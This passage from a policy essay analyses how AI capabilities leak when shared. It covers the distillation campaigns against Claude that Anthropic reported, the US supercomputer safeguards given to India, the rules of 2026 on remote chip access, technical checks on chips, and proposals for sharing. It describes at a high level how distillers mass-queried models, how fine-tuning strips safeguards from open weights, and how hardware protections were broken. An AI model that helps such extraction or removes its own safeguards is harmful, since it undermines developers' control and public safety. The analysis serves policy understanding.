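The most detailed public evidence is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies concentrated on coding, software tool use, and the reasoning a model needs to carry out long tasks by itself. Anthropic used technical records to link the accounts to the companies and, in DeepSeek's case, to particular researchers.

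None of these companies had been promised a share of the benefits, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. The case shows how hard it is for a leader to keep one country's laboratories from using a service that it sells to most of the world. A pledge to give China official access might also add less leakage than it seems to, since some Chinese companies already had access.

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the exchanges totaled between 150 and 400 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $1.5 million to $4 million, a small sum compared with the cost of training a leading model. CNAS compares the total with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used to refine R1, the model that made it famous, and concludes that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude".

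That comparison overstates the case, at least for DeepSeek. A third of the total would be 8 to 21 times the size of R1's set of examples, but DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If each company's exchanges were of average length, DeepSeek received about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's set, and MiniMax received 120 to 325 billion. These figures cover only what Anthropic detected, so the true amounts could be much higher.

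Google has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models, but did not say who was behind it. In a February memo to a House of Representatives committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American AI capabilities, according to Mahmood, who later testified to the same committee.

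All three American companies compete with the firms they accuse or suspect. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China, and it argues in its disclosure that distillation strengthens the case for them. Without knowing about distillation, it says, people would take the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories as a sign that the limits had failed. These interests don't disprove the exchanges, and the three companies' accounts are broadly consistent. But Anthropic could see only what the Chinese companies asked and received, not how much the answers improved their models.

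The US government took up the complaint on 23 April, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum known as NSTM-4, signed by its director, Michael Kratsios. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes its central claim, that foreign entities based mainly in China are running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Kratsios accepted that the resulting models don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) describes the memorandum as the first major American response to the companies' complaints. The government cited its own information but published none that outsiders could use to check the companies' claims.

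In September the NSA, an American intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency. It named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three that Anthropic had named. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the agencies as saying that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that Beijing ordered them.

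China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry has a clear interest in denying the accusations, just as Anthropic does in making its own.

Reuters, which had less at stake, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and AsiaOne published the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). These documents are useful because Chinese researchers and companies wrote many of them and had little reason to invent a dependence on American models. In one paper from November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model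 and had another OpenAI model translate them. The team used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The Reuters review also found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industry, and that Beijing encourages it as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The government documents don't tell companies to distil American models in particular. Much of the distillation Reuters found was therefore probably meant to make factories cheaper to run, which is the sort of benefit a sharing pledge is supposed to provide.

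### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

Informed people disagree widely about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. The American agencies wrote that it forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design had mattered too. Toner thinks distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the main factor, and warns against policies that assume Chinese advances rest on theft alone.

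Nobody outside the companies can run the experiment that would show how much distillation improves Chinese models. CNAS explains that researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and keep everything else the same. They would need the company's starting model and private data, and the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are ambiguous evidence of distillation's effect. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and software than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because science and software skills are easier to extract or because Chinese companies chose to work on what customers pay for.

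CNAS still thinks there is enough evidence for governments to act. It argues that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't go to this trouble unless it helped them. Some Chinese researchers have spoken of their industry's reliance on shortcuts, and the research group Epoch AI found that distillation improved publicly available models on specific tests. These points make it very likely that distillation is worth its cost. But distillation costs a few million dollars, which would be worth spending even to save a company only a few weeks, so these points don't show that it is the main cause of China's progress. Toner's view fits the public evidence better than the agencies' view does.

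Distillation is also better suited to catching up than to overtaking. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* puts the average lag of Chinese models behind the American frontier at about seven months since 2023. A company that learns from each new American model might keep that lag from growing. During its distillation campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release.

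Distillation helps the follower keep up. A leader content to stay seven months ahead loses little from this, but one that expects its lead to compound, as in Sytsma's model, could lose a great deal.

If the company that did the distilling publishes its model's weights, other developers can also use that model or distil from it. Anthropic warns that distilled copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using the original model to make weapons. Even a leader that trusts a recipient would therefore have to consider who else might use or distil from the recipient's models.

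American politicians have reacted much as if they feared arming a rival. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would allow sanctions on companies responsible for unauthorised distillation, and in November Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. But they have had other considerations besides leakage. In January the administration had made it easier for Chinese companies to get permission to buy some advanced chips, which probably add more to a rival's capability than chatbot answers do. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration also supports American companies that publish their models' weights.

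### Putting the model straight to work

A rival can benefit from a general-purpose model without training a student model on its outputs. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies. A rival laboratory with access to the same models can get the same help. If it has 1,000 engineers and the service makes each of them 50% more productive, it gains the equivalent of 500 more engineers for as long as it subscribes. All of its engineers' requests would look like ordinary programming.

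The DeepSeek campaign included some of this. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, work that a laboratory might otherwise give to its own staff or model. Such help would become much more valuable close to an intelligence explosion, which Toner says many AI researchers consider possible. Access to the best model would then be like access to the best research team in the world, and users could gain as much from a subscription as from a transfer of know-how.

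Military use may combine direct help with distillation. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in July and found that researchers linked to the Chinese military had trained specialised defence systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The resulting small models can run on local computers, so their users no longer need the American service. A research paper doesn't establish that a system works well or that soldiers rely on it. Just Security cites stronger evidence of real use, dozens of military purchasing contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, but nobody knows how much those models were distilled from American ones.

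Of the direct uses of AI models, cyberattack has caused the most alarm. Amodei cites Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in 2026, as proof that AI models are now "tools of global and national strategic consequence", because of what it could do to banks, infrastructure and national security. Attackers and defenders need the same skill, so a model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a thief get in.

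Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than putting it on general sale, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. It later announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. When these organisations repair software used worldwide, people in other countries also become safer, even without access to the model. The United States tried to do something similar with satellites by sharing the telephone service they provided without sharing the rocket technology.

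Repaired software is a good example of a benefit with little leakage, but it carries some risk. Attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was, so a country that installs repairs slowly may be in more danger for a while. Countries outside the programme also have to trust that someone inside it will examine the software they depend on.

It is hard to tell whether limiting access also protected Mythos Preview from distillation. The models named in news reports on the September advisory seem to have been on general sale. The most advanced one CyberScoop mentions is Fable 5, which Anthropic was selling at the time. Perhaps the Chinese companies could not access Mythos Preview, or perhaps nobody has detected or disclosed an attempt.

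### What each restriction prevents, and what it costs

An owner that wants to share more widely than this can limit the service in other ways, but honest users lose something with each of them.

| Restriction | Leakage it reduces | What can still leak | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow model, for example one for medical diagnosis | Help with anything outside its field | Skill in that field | Help with everything else |
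| An older model | Whatever rivals can already do for themselves | Dangerous skills the old model already had | The newest abilities |
| Filtered answers | Help with weapons; detailed reasoning | Ordinary help with code and research | Explanations, and some legitimate science |
| Monitoring | Misuse with a recognisable pattern | Harmful work that looks ordinary | Privacy |
| Limits on use | Collection of answers in bulk | Small, well-chosen sets of answers | Large projects |
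| The power to withdraw access | All later use | Everything already learned | A service they can rely on |

Sharing older models may be the best compromise. If China's own models are seven months behind, a Chinese laboratory has little to gain from an American model that is a year old. A country with no AI industry would still get nearly everything a year-old model can do, and some people there might not notice the difference from the newest one. However, age doesn't make a model less dangerous to the public. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen can still do so a year later. The compromise also gets worse as AI progress speeds up, because a year-old model is then much further behind the best.

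Offering narrow models works better against dangers that don't fade, because a model that only reads X-rays is little help with a cyberattack. But the leader has to build or adapt a model for each need, and some narrow fields, such as drug design, are themselves sensitive.

A national limit on use low enough to prevent distillation on the scale Anthropic has disclosed would make the service almost useless to the public. Suppose 50 million people in a country each ask five questions a day, and a question and its answer take about 1,000 tokens. The country would use 250 billion tokens a day. The three distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed used 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, or about 14 to 38 hours of that country's normal use. Limits for each user could work better, provided the owner knows who the users are.

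Monitoring and filtering have to separate a few distillers from many other users. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which is harmless from one person and suspicious only when thousands of versions arrive together. Suppose one user in 1,000 is a distiller, and a detector catches 90% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would catch 900 distillers and flag 9,990 innocent people, about eleven for each distiller caught.

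In their September advisory, the American agencies suggested that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Such mistakes would be especially serious in a service that a leader had promised to share. A doctor whose hospital sends thousands of similar questions about scans could look like a distiller, and a subtly wrong answer might harm a patient, whereas a refusal would at least not mislead the doctor.

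Monitoring reduces the recipient's privacy even when it is accurate. A government that uses the service to draft laws or plan its budget lets the leader read its drafts. Companies face a smaller version of the problem. CNAS notes that Amazon's cloud business promises customers that it won't show their questions to the developers of the models it offers, which reassures customers but may prevent the developers from noticing distillation.

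The owner's power to withdraw access most clearly separates a service from a gift of weights. Withdrawal works well against direct use, since the rival laboratory loses its 500 imaginary engineers on the day the leader closes its account. It is much less effective against distillation. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that an American model can answer a hard question once, and a Chinese team can then keep the answer and train on it. A model trained this way remains useful until better models overtake it.

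The longer distilled skills stay useful, the less leakage a leader can tolerate. For a leader with a clear lead, the earlier limit of 0.3 for one year of danger falls to 0.15 if the skills stay useful for two years. A service is therefore easier to share than permanent know-how with the same leakage, although the recipient may hesitate to make its hospitals depend on something the leader can switch off.

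### What is left after removing the dangerous parts

Dennis and colleagues doubt that restrictions can solve the problem, because excluding the capabilities that matter for security may be difficult and may leave a service with little value. The evidence from 2026 supports the first concern more strongly than the second.

Those capabilities are difficult to exclude from a general-purpose model. The Chinese companies targeted coding, tool use and long tasks, which many businesses also pay for. An owner can have its model refuse to write computer viruses, but it would lose many of its customers if the model refused all programming. Even if a model wrote no code, distillers could still learn from how it reasons about other things.

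How much value an AI service would keep without coding and scientific research depends on the recipient. Suppose those uses make up 60% of the service's value to a rich country with a large software industry. Removing them leaves 40%. In a poor country where people mostly want medical advice, school lessons and help with farming, they might make up only 10%, leaving 90%. Dennis and colleagues are probably too pessimistic about such countries, which include most of those that need help.

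A rival is much more like the rich country, which makes a bargain harder for the leader to get. China could get medical advice and school lessons from its own models, so it would have little reason to give up its AI programme for a restricted American service. A cautious leader would also remove most of the parts of the service that China would want.

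## Computing power and model weights: can their use be supervised?

A recipient with computing power could run any model it liked or train a new one, whereas a subscriber to the leader's AI service can only put questions to the leader's model. Nearly all AI work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which AI chips do very quickly. The chips that read a hospital's scans can therefore, without modification, train a rival to the leader's best model or pick out tanks in satellite photographs. By contrast, producing bomb material with a nuclear reactor also requires a separate reprocessing plant.

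A leader that shares chips therefore has to supervise what people do with them. The United States tried this with supercomputers in the 1980s and 1990s.

### A supercomputer for the monsoon

In the mid-1980s India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported at the end of 1986 that such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Slower computers took more than 150 hours, by which time most of the ten days had passed. But a supercomputer could also help design nuclear weapons. India had already exploded a nuclear device, and its main arms supplier was the Soviet Union, so Washington worried that India would use the computer to develop bombs and that Soviet spies would gain access to it.

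The two governments were deadlocked over safeguards for a year. American negotiators had wanted Americans to operate the machine and make surprise inspections. India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty, and the Americans reportedly gave way, although the terms stayed secret. India also had to accept a smaller computer. It had asked for the two-processor Cray XMP-24, but in October 1987 it got permission to buy the single-processor XMP-14 for about $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. This limited how much computing power India got but not how advanced the technology was, since the processors in the two models were identical, according to an Indian minister's statement to the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of parliament.

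The Cray went into service at a forecasting centre in New Delhi in March 1989. Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray* that it stayed under direct American security until 1994 and that the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. This seems to conflict with the report that Washington had dropped its demand to operate the machine, but perhaps Americans guarded it while Indians ran it.

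The general American rules of the time are better documented. In *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) describe a Supercomputer Safeguards Plan with two kinds of control. "Hard" controls, meant to prevent misuse, restricted who could enter the room, who got a password and which programs could run, and kept the machine off all networks. "Soft" controls, meant to detect misuse, required supervisors to log every program and inspect the log daily. The log recorded who ran a program and for how long, but Goodman and colleagues concede that this wasn't enough to identify the problem the program was solving.

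*Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) recounts the one report of the Indian safeguards in action. In 1992 the Times of India complained that the weather centre had turned away engineers who needed "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray cited the episode as proof that the safeguards worked, though it had a sale to defend. Nobody seems to have shown publicly that India misused the machine, but that is weak evidence of compliance, given how little the logs could reveal.

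Cray was defending the sale of a second supercomputer to India, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Although India appeared to have behaved well with the first machine, American officials argued for two years about how to stop it from diverting the second to weapons work. India gave up on the purchase in December 1992.

### India builds its own

In 1988, the year it signed the contract for the XMP-14, India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build supercomputers. According to Kuvelkar's *Supercomputing in India* (2019), the centre delivered its first machine, the PARAM 8000, in July 1991 after 300 person-years of work. Its engineers built the machine by linking many transputers, small processors that a British company had designed. More than a million transputers were in circulation by the early 1990s, so the United States had little hope of controlling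 them.

According to Auerbach, by 1993 the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had failed to get for Bangalore. PARAMs sold for as little as $350,000, and India could use its own in its nuclear programme without anyone's permission.

That comparison probably overstates the PARAM's performance, because linked processors rarely reach their theoretical speed. Martin and Raghuram quote an engineer who had helped move a weather program from the Cray to the PARAM and found the results inexact and the machine unstable. The engineer had since joined Cray's parent company. C-DAC's director replied that the program had originally been written for a Cray. But India's main nuclear laboratory, which had built its own supercomputer, was also planning to buy a Cray. In 2019 India's three fastest computers were all Crays, including one at the institute in Bangalore.

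Kuvelkar, who works at C-DAC, traces the centre's founding to America's refusal to sell India a supercomputer. The United States did sell India one, but only a smaller model with conditions attached, and India had reason to expect more refusals. As with Europe's Ariane rocket, the restrictions probably strengthened an existing wish for independence. American supervision may well have kept weapons engineers from using one Cray, but it couldn't stop them from using other computers.

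### Easy and hard machines to watch

The United States supervised a weather computer in Hong Kong even more closely. Tech Monitor reported that the machine sat behind a glazed wall under 24-hour camera surveillance. Only a handful of cleared officers could use it, and a senior forecaster at the observatory was not among them. Such close supervision was at least practical, because a weather centre runs much the same program every day and needs few people to run it.

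Universities are harder to supervise. In 1994 the US government approved the export of a Cray supercomputer to a network of Israeli universities, several of which it believed were helping with nuclear weapons or missiles. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* reports that Cray's staff could inspect the machine at any time but wouldn't watch it constantly, and couldn't disable it if they found misuse. The Israelis were allowed to design aircraft on it, and even an expert would have found it nearly impossible to tell the airflow calculations for an aircraft from those for a missile. The Wisconsin Project campaigns against such exports, but its point about airflow is hard to dispute.

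An AI leader would face the same difference. It could probably tell whether a small cluster of chips in a hospital was running the one medical model it had approved, but it would struggle to supervise a national research centre where thousands of scientists trained their own models.

Supervision of supercomputers also became outdated quickly. In the early 1990s the safeguards applied to machines capable of 195 million operations a second. A few years later, machines capable of up to 7 billion didn't need a security plan, and the United States let one go to an Israeli military site that American staff could not enter, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*. In 1998 China agreed to let American officials check where some exported computers were, but not how they were being used. In *Export Controls* (2000), the GAO, Congress's audit office,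 called the whole system ineffective.

The United States is in a stronger position with AI chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and nobody can match those chips by wiring together cheap processors from a shop.

### Owning chips, renting them and buying answers

A leader can share compute by handing over chips, renting out remote access to them, or selling a finished service. If the recipient keeps the chips on its own soil, the leader sees only what inspectors are allowed to see, and can do little about misuse except refuse to send more. With a finished service, the leader chooses the model and can read the questions users send it.

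Renting chips falls in between. The chips stay in the provider's building, and the customer sends its programs and data over the internet. The provider knows how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and can end the contract. But a customer that rents chips for three months to train a model can copy the finished weights to its own computers, and the provider can't get them back by ending the contract.

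In 1994 Goodman and colleagues thought that remote use of a government-run computer in a NATO country carried the least risk of diversion. By 2026 the US government regarded remote use as a loophole, mainly because the computers were now in commercial data centres, many of them in Southeast Asia, whose operators had strong reasons to accept Chinese customers.

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could lawfully rent remote access to such chips in Malaysia. The Commerce Department had decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely didn't count as an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

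A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provided such computing power have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must identify their end users.

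"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek has said it trained V3, the model R1 was built on, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips with the same nominal speed. On 760 chips, that would take about five months. The threshold is far above what a hospital needs, but a Chinese company that stayed under it could still train a model like V3, which was one of China's leading models two years earlier.

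A company might also try to rent just under the limit in each of several places. The rule accounts for this by adding together data centres that are networked to work as one.

The rule mostly regulates who rents chips and how many they rent. It has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. Whoever enforces this exception will need a way to tell whether chips supposedly used for recommendations are training a language model instead.

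### How much a Chinese laboratory gets from rented chips

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters cited people familiar with Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that rents chips overseas. They said the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026).

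A simple calculation gives a sense of what this implies. Suppose the time between releases depends only on computing power, and Moonshot loses a fraction $r$ of what it has. An interval of $T$ months then becomes

$$T' = \frac{T}{1-r}$$

For six months to become twelve, $r$ has to be one half. On this crude assumption, Moonshot gets at least half of its useful computing from chips abroad.

Doubling the time between releases would add three months to Moonshot's average lag behind the American frontier, if each new model were as close to the frontier on its release date as before. Customers would on average be using a model six months old instead of three. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months, so the increase would be large, though it wouldn't double the lag. The lag would grow further if Moonshot also had to train smaller models.

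The estimate is a forecast from anonymous sources, and Moonshot has a commercial interest in how people see the rule. Nobody has yet observed the rule's effect, which is hard to isolate because American companies have also become better at blocking distillation. Z.AI, another Chinese company, is already behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and one source blamed the delay partly on those defences. The same source thought the new rule could delay the launch to 2027. Companies also adapt. In November Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says matches models three or four times the size.

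Still, the report fits what Chinese developers have said before. *The H20 Problem*, published by IFP, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying "Money has never been the problem for us" and blaming chip bans instead.

Leakage from rented chips is close to total when an AI laboratory uses them to build AI, and close to zero when a hospital uses the same chips to read scans. A leader therefore can't use Moonshot's estimate to predict how much would leak if it promised computing time to a whole country. That depends on who in the country gets the chips, and on whether anybody can check.

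### What technical checks could verify

Cloud providers can already count how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and engineers have proposed several ways to detect whether those chips are training a model. Thousands of chips training a model together exchange data constantly for weeks, whereas chips that run a finished model for users can work in small groups and are usually busier by day. This difference is shrinking because much modern training consists of letting a model attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts, so the chips spend most of their time producing answers, as they would for users. Even a provider that could detect training perfectly wouldn't know from that whether the new model was meant for designing drugs or poisons.

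Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes 4 milliseconds in total, the chip can be no more than 400 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could thus confirm that a chip was still near Malaysia and not in China. A slow reply proves little, since the network might just be busy. The check also can't reveal who is using the chip remotely, which is the problem the November rule addresses.

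Some proposals would restrict the chip itself. One, which RAND researchers described in 2024, would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips, so that nobody could combine small groups into a cluster large enough to train a leading model. Another would make a chip stop working unless the seller renewed its licence. Both ideas have precedents from the 1990s. In 1994 American engineers were developing software that would shut a computer down unless its manufacturer updated it. In 1998 GAO recommended that government agencies evaluate possible safeguards, including physical changes to exported computers that would stop buyers from upgrading them, but the agencies never examined those changes.

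| Check | What it would verify | What it would miss | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying customers and counting chips | Who rents, how much and for how long | What they compute; customers behind front companies | In use; the November rule requires data centres to identify some users |
| Workload patterns | Whether many chips are training one model | What the model is for; disguised training | Mostly research |
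| Location by signal delay | That a chip is within a certain distance | Who is using it remotely | Working software, but voluntary |
| Limits on linking chips | That a cluster is too small for large training runs | Dangerous work that needs few chips | Design stage |
| Expiring licences | That the seller still approves | What the chip does between renewals | Design stage |

Nvidia announced optional location software in late 2025, and Tang reports that a Senate proposal would have the Commerce Department track AI chips. The chip-level restrictions are less developed, and Nvidia's experience with a similar limit is discouraging. In 2021 it sold graphics cards designed to run at half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by the following year miners could get around it on most of the others.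 The miners were only after money, whereas a government that wanted to unlock its chips could assign a national laboratory to the work.

### MIRI's scheme for permitted uses

The fullest plan for supervised compute comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. In November 2025 it published a draft international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for now. The agreement would have to allow some uses of AI chips while preventing others, as would a plan for sharing AI's benefits, although that was not MIRI's purpose.

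Under the draft, owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site that the coalition monitors. Nobody could train a model with more than $10^{24}$ operations. Training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. The coalition could make exceptions for fields it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

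The limits are consistent with each other, because 16 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to reach $10^{24}$ operations. A hidden cluster of that size therefore isn't much of a threat. The 760 chips that a Chinese customer can still rent under the American rule would reach that total in under six weeks.

Inspectors would combine evidence such as camera footage, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeats of the work a data centre's owner has declared. They would rerun random pieces of that work on a computer they trust and see whether the results match. If 5% of the pieces were false and inspectors reran 50, they would have a probability of $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%, of catching at least one. Rerunning declared work wouldn't reveal undeclared work, so they would also need the cameras and power measurements. If they couldn't establish what some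 chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

MIRI admits that better training methods could undermine the limits. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a run of $10^{24}$ operations would achieve what now takes $8 \times 10^{24}$. The draft therefore also restricts AI research, which is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips. MIRI accepts that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

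Under the draft, the United States and China would accept the same inspectors, so the leader would give up its race for superintelligence along with everyone else. If the leader instead inspected the recipient's data centres and kept its own closed, its demand would be closer to the one India rejected in 1986. China, which has its own nuclear weapons and chip factories, could refuse more easily than India did.

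### Weights that nobody can recall

Inspectors can do even less about weights, because a trained model is just a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. Every copy works as well as the original. A company that regrets publishing a model can delete the download page and ban military use in the licence, but it has no way to find or disable the copies. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by retraining it, usually for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

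Running a large model for millions of people still takes many chips. A leader that released weights but controlled chips could therefore prevent a rival from running a million artificial researchers at once. It could do little to stop a small group from getting help with a pathogen, because a single server may be enough for that.

American law now treats computing power and model weights differently. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule that tightened control over rented chips also abolished the export category for model weights. That category, created by a January 2025 regulation that the government never enforced, covered only weights that companies kept private.

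A leader might try to share weights without giving them up by encrypting them so that they can be read only inside a protected part of the chip. A hospital could then run the model on its own premises without being able to copy it. Nvidia has sold chips with this kind of protection since the H100. But in 2025 academic researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract the secret keys behind several such systems. They needed physical access to the machine, which a recipient would have if the server were in its own building. The leader could keep the server in its own country, but then the recipient would be renting again.

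## Proposals for what to share, and the objections of those who would receive it

Nobody can yet hand over chips or model weights and be sure how the recipient will use them, so anyone designing a sharing plan has to decide who may have them. Aschenbrenner's deal and several others would keep them with the leader and its friends and give everyone else products, money or a service. Other proposals would spread AI so widely that no country has a commanding lead.

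### Keeping the chips among allies

Amodei argues for a coalition of democracies because he believes AI will soon be the main source of military and economic power. He imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. Its owner could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacturing and weapons research. A country three years behind might be as helpless as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

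Members would share chips and chip-making equipment and deny both to adversaries. They would also defend each other with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences, coordinate their safety rules, and reject AI-powered repression at home. Amodei is vaguer about developing countries, but gives the example that common rules for approving medicines could speed up the testing of AI-designed drugs. He hopes every country will eventually join, and would make staying outside less and less attractive.

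Leakage between members would be almost total, since an ally with plenty of chips could build a leading model of its own. This is harmless under the plan's assumption that allies will stay allies. That assumption seems reasonable for a few years, though Washington resented Japan's gains in the late 1980s. A more immediate risk is that members would pass capability to outsiders, much as data centres in Southeast Asia have rented American chips to Chinese companies.

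Some members would have leverage over the United States. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build the lithography machines needed to make them. If Washington cut off the Netherlands, the Dutch could do serious damage in return, whereas Malawi could not. Amodei's promise is therefore more believable to the rich countries that would found the coalition than to the poor ones that might join later.

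Chips for Peace, by O'Keefe, who also co-wrote the Windfall Clause, gives poorer countries a larger role. The United States and its allies would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and use export controls to stop non-members from undercutting them. The benefits would partly compensate members for accepting limits on what they build. Each recipient could choose from options including subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for running them, training for local experts, and cash.

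O'Keefe worries that a recipient could receive chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Sharing therefore has to be "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection". Most of the proposed benefits are robust to defection. A recipient that leaves loses its access to models and its reserved computing power. It keeps the cash and training it received, but these are of limited use for building a leading model without chips.

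The same design gives a recipient little protection if the leader defects. O'Keefe suggests that members could agree on procedures to restrain the most powerful among them, and a state that broke the rules would risk expulsion. But the other members seem unlikely to expel the United States, which is home to Nvidia, the largest cloud providers and most of the leading AI developers.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter rule for hardware, under which no state could import advanced chips unless an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This would give governments a strong reason to pass such regulation. But exporters would learn little from the certificate about what a country's army did with its chips.

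### Giving everyone a share

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argues that superintelligence will be safest if everybody can use it. He thinks safety comes from a balance of power, and that people who hoped an absolute power would provide for them have usually been disappointed. The historical record mostly supports the second claim. If each person had a superintelligent agent working for them, nobody would have to rely on a leader's generosity.

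Under Zuckerberg's plan, however, people would still have to rely on Meta. It would offer free versions to billions of people and auction extra computing power, so that it goes to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". But bids depend on wealth as well as need. A foreign weapons laboratory could outbid a million farmers unless Meta refused to serve it. The plan therefore spreads the use of AI much more widely than control over it, and it leaks in the same ways as any other AI service.

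Publishing weights would also spread control. Microsoft (2026) organised an open letter in July 2026 arguing that open-weight models would spread AI's benefits broadly and extend American leadership. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signers, including Nvidia and Amazon, and reads the letter as an attempt to dissuade the US government from restricting such models. Many of these companies, most obviously Nvidia, would profit from wider use of AI.

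The United States can share AI and still lead if developers abroad come to depend on American models and tools. But a Chinese laboratory would also get a permanent copy of any model that was published. That copy would add little unless the model was better than the strong ones Chinese companies already publish.

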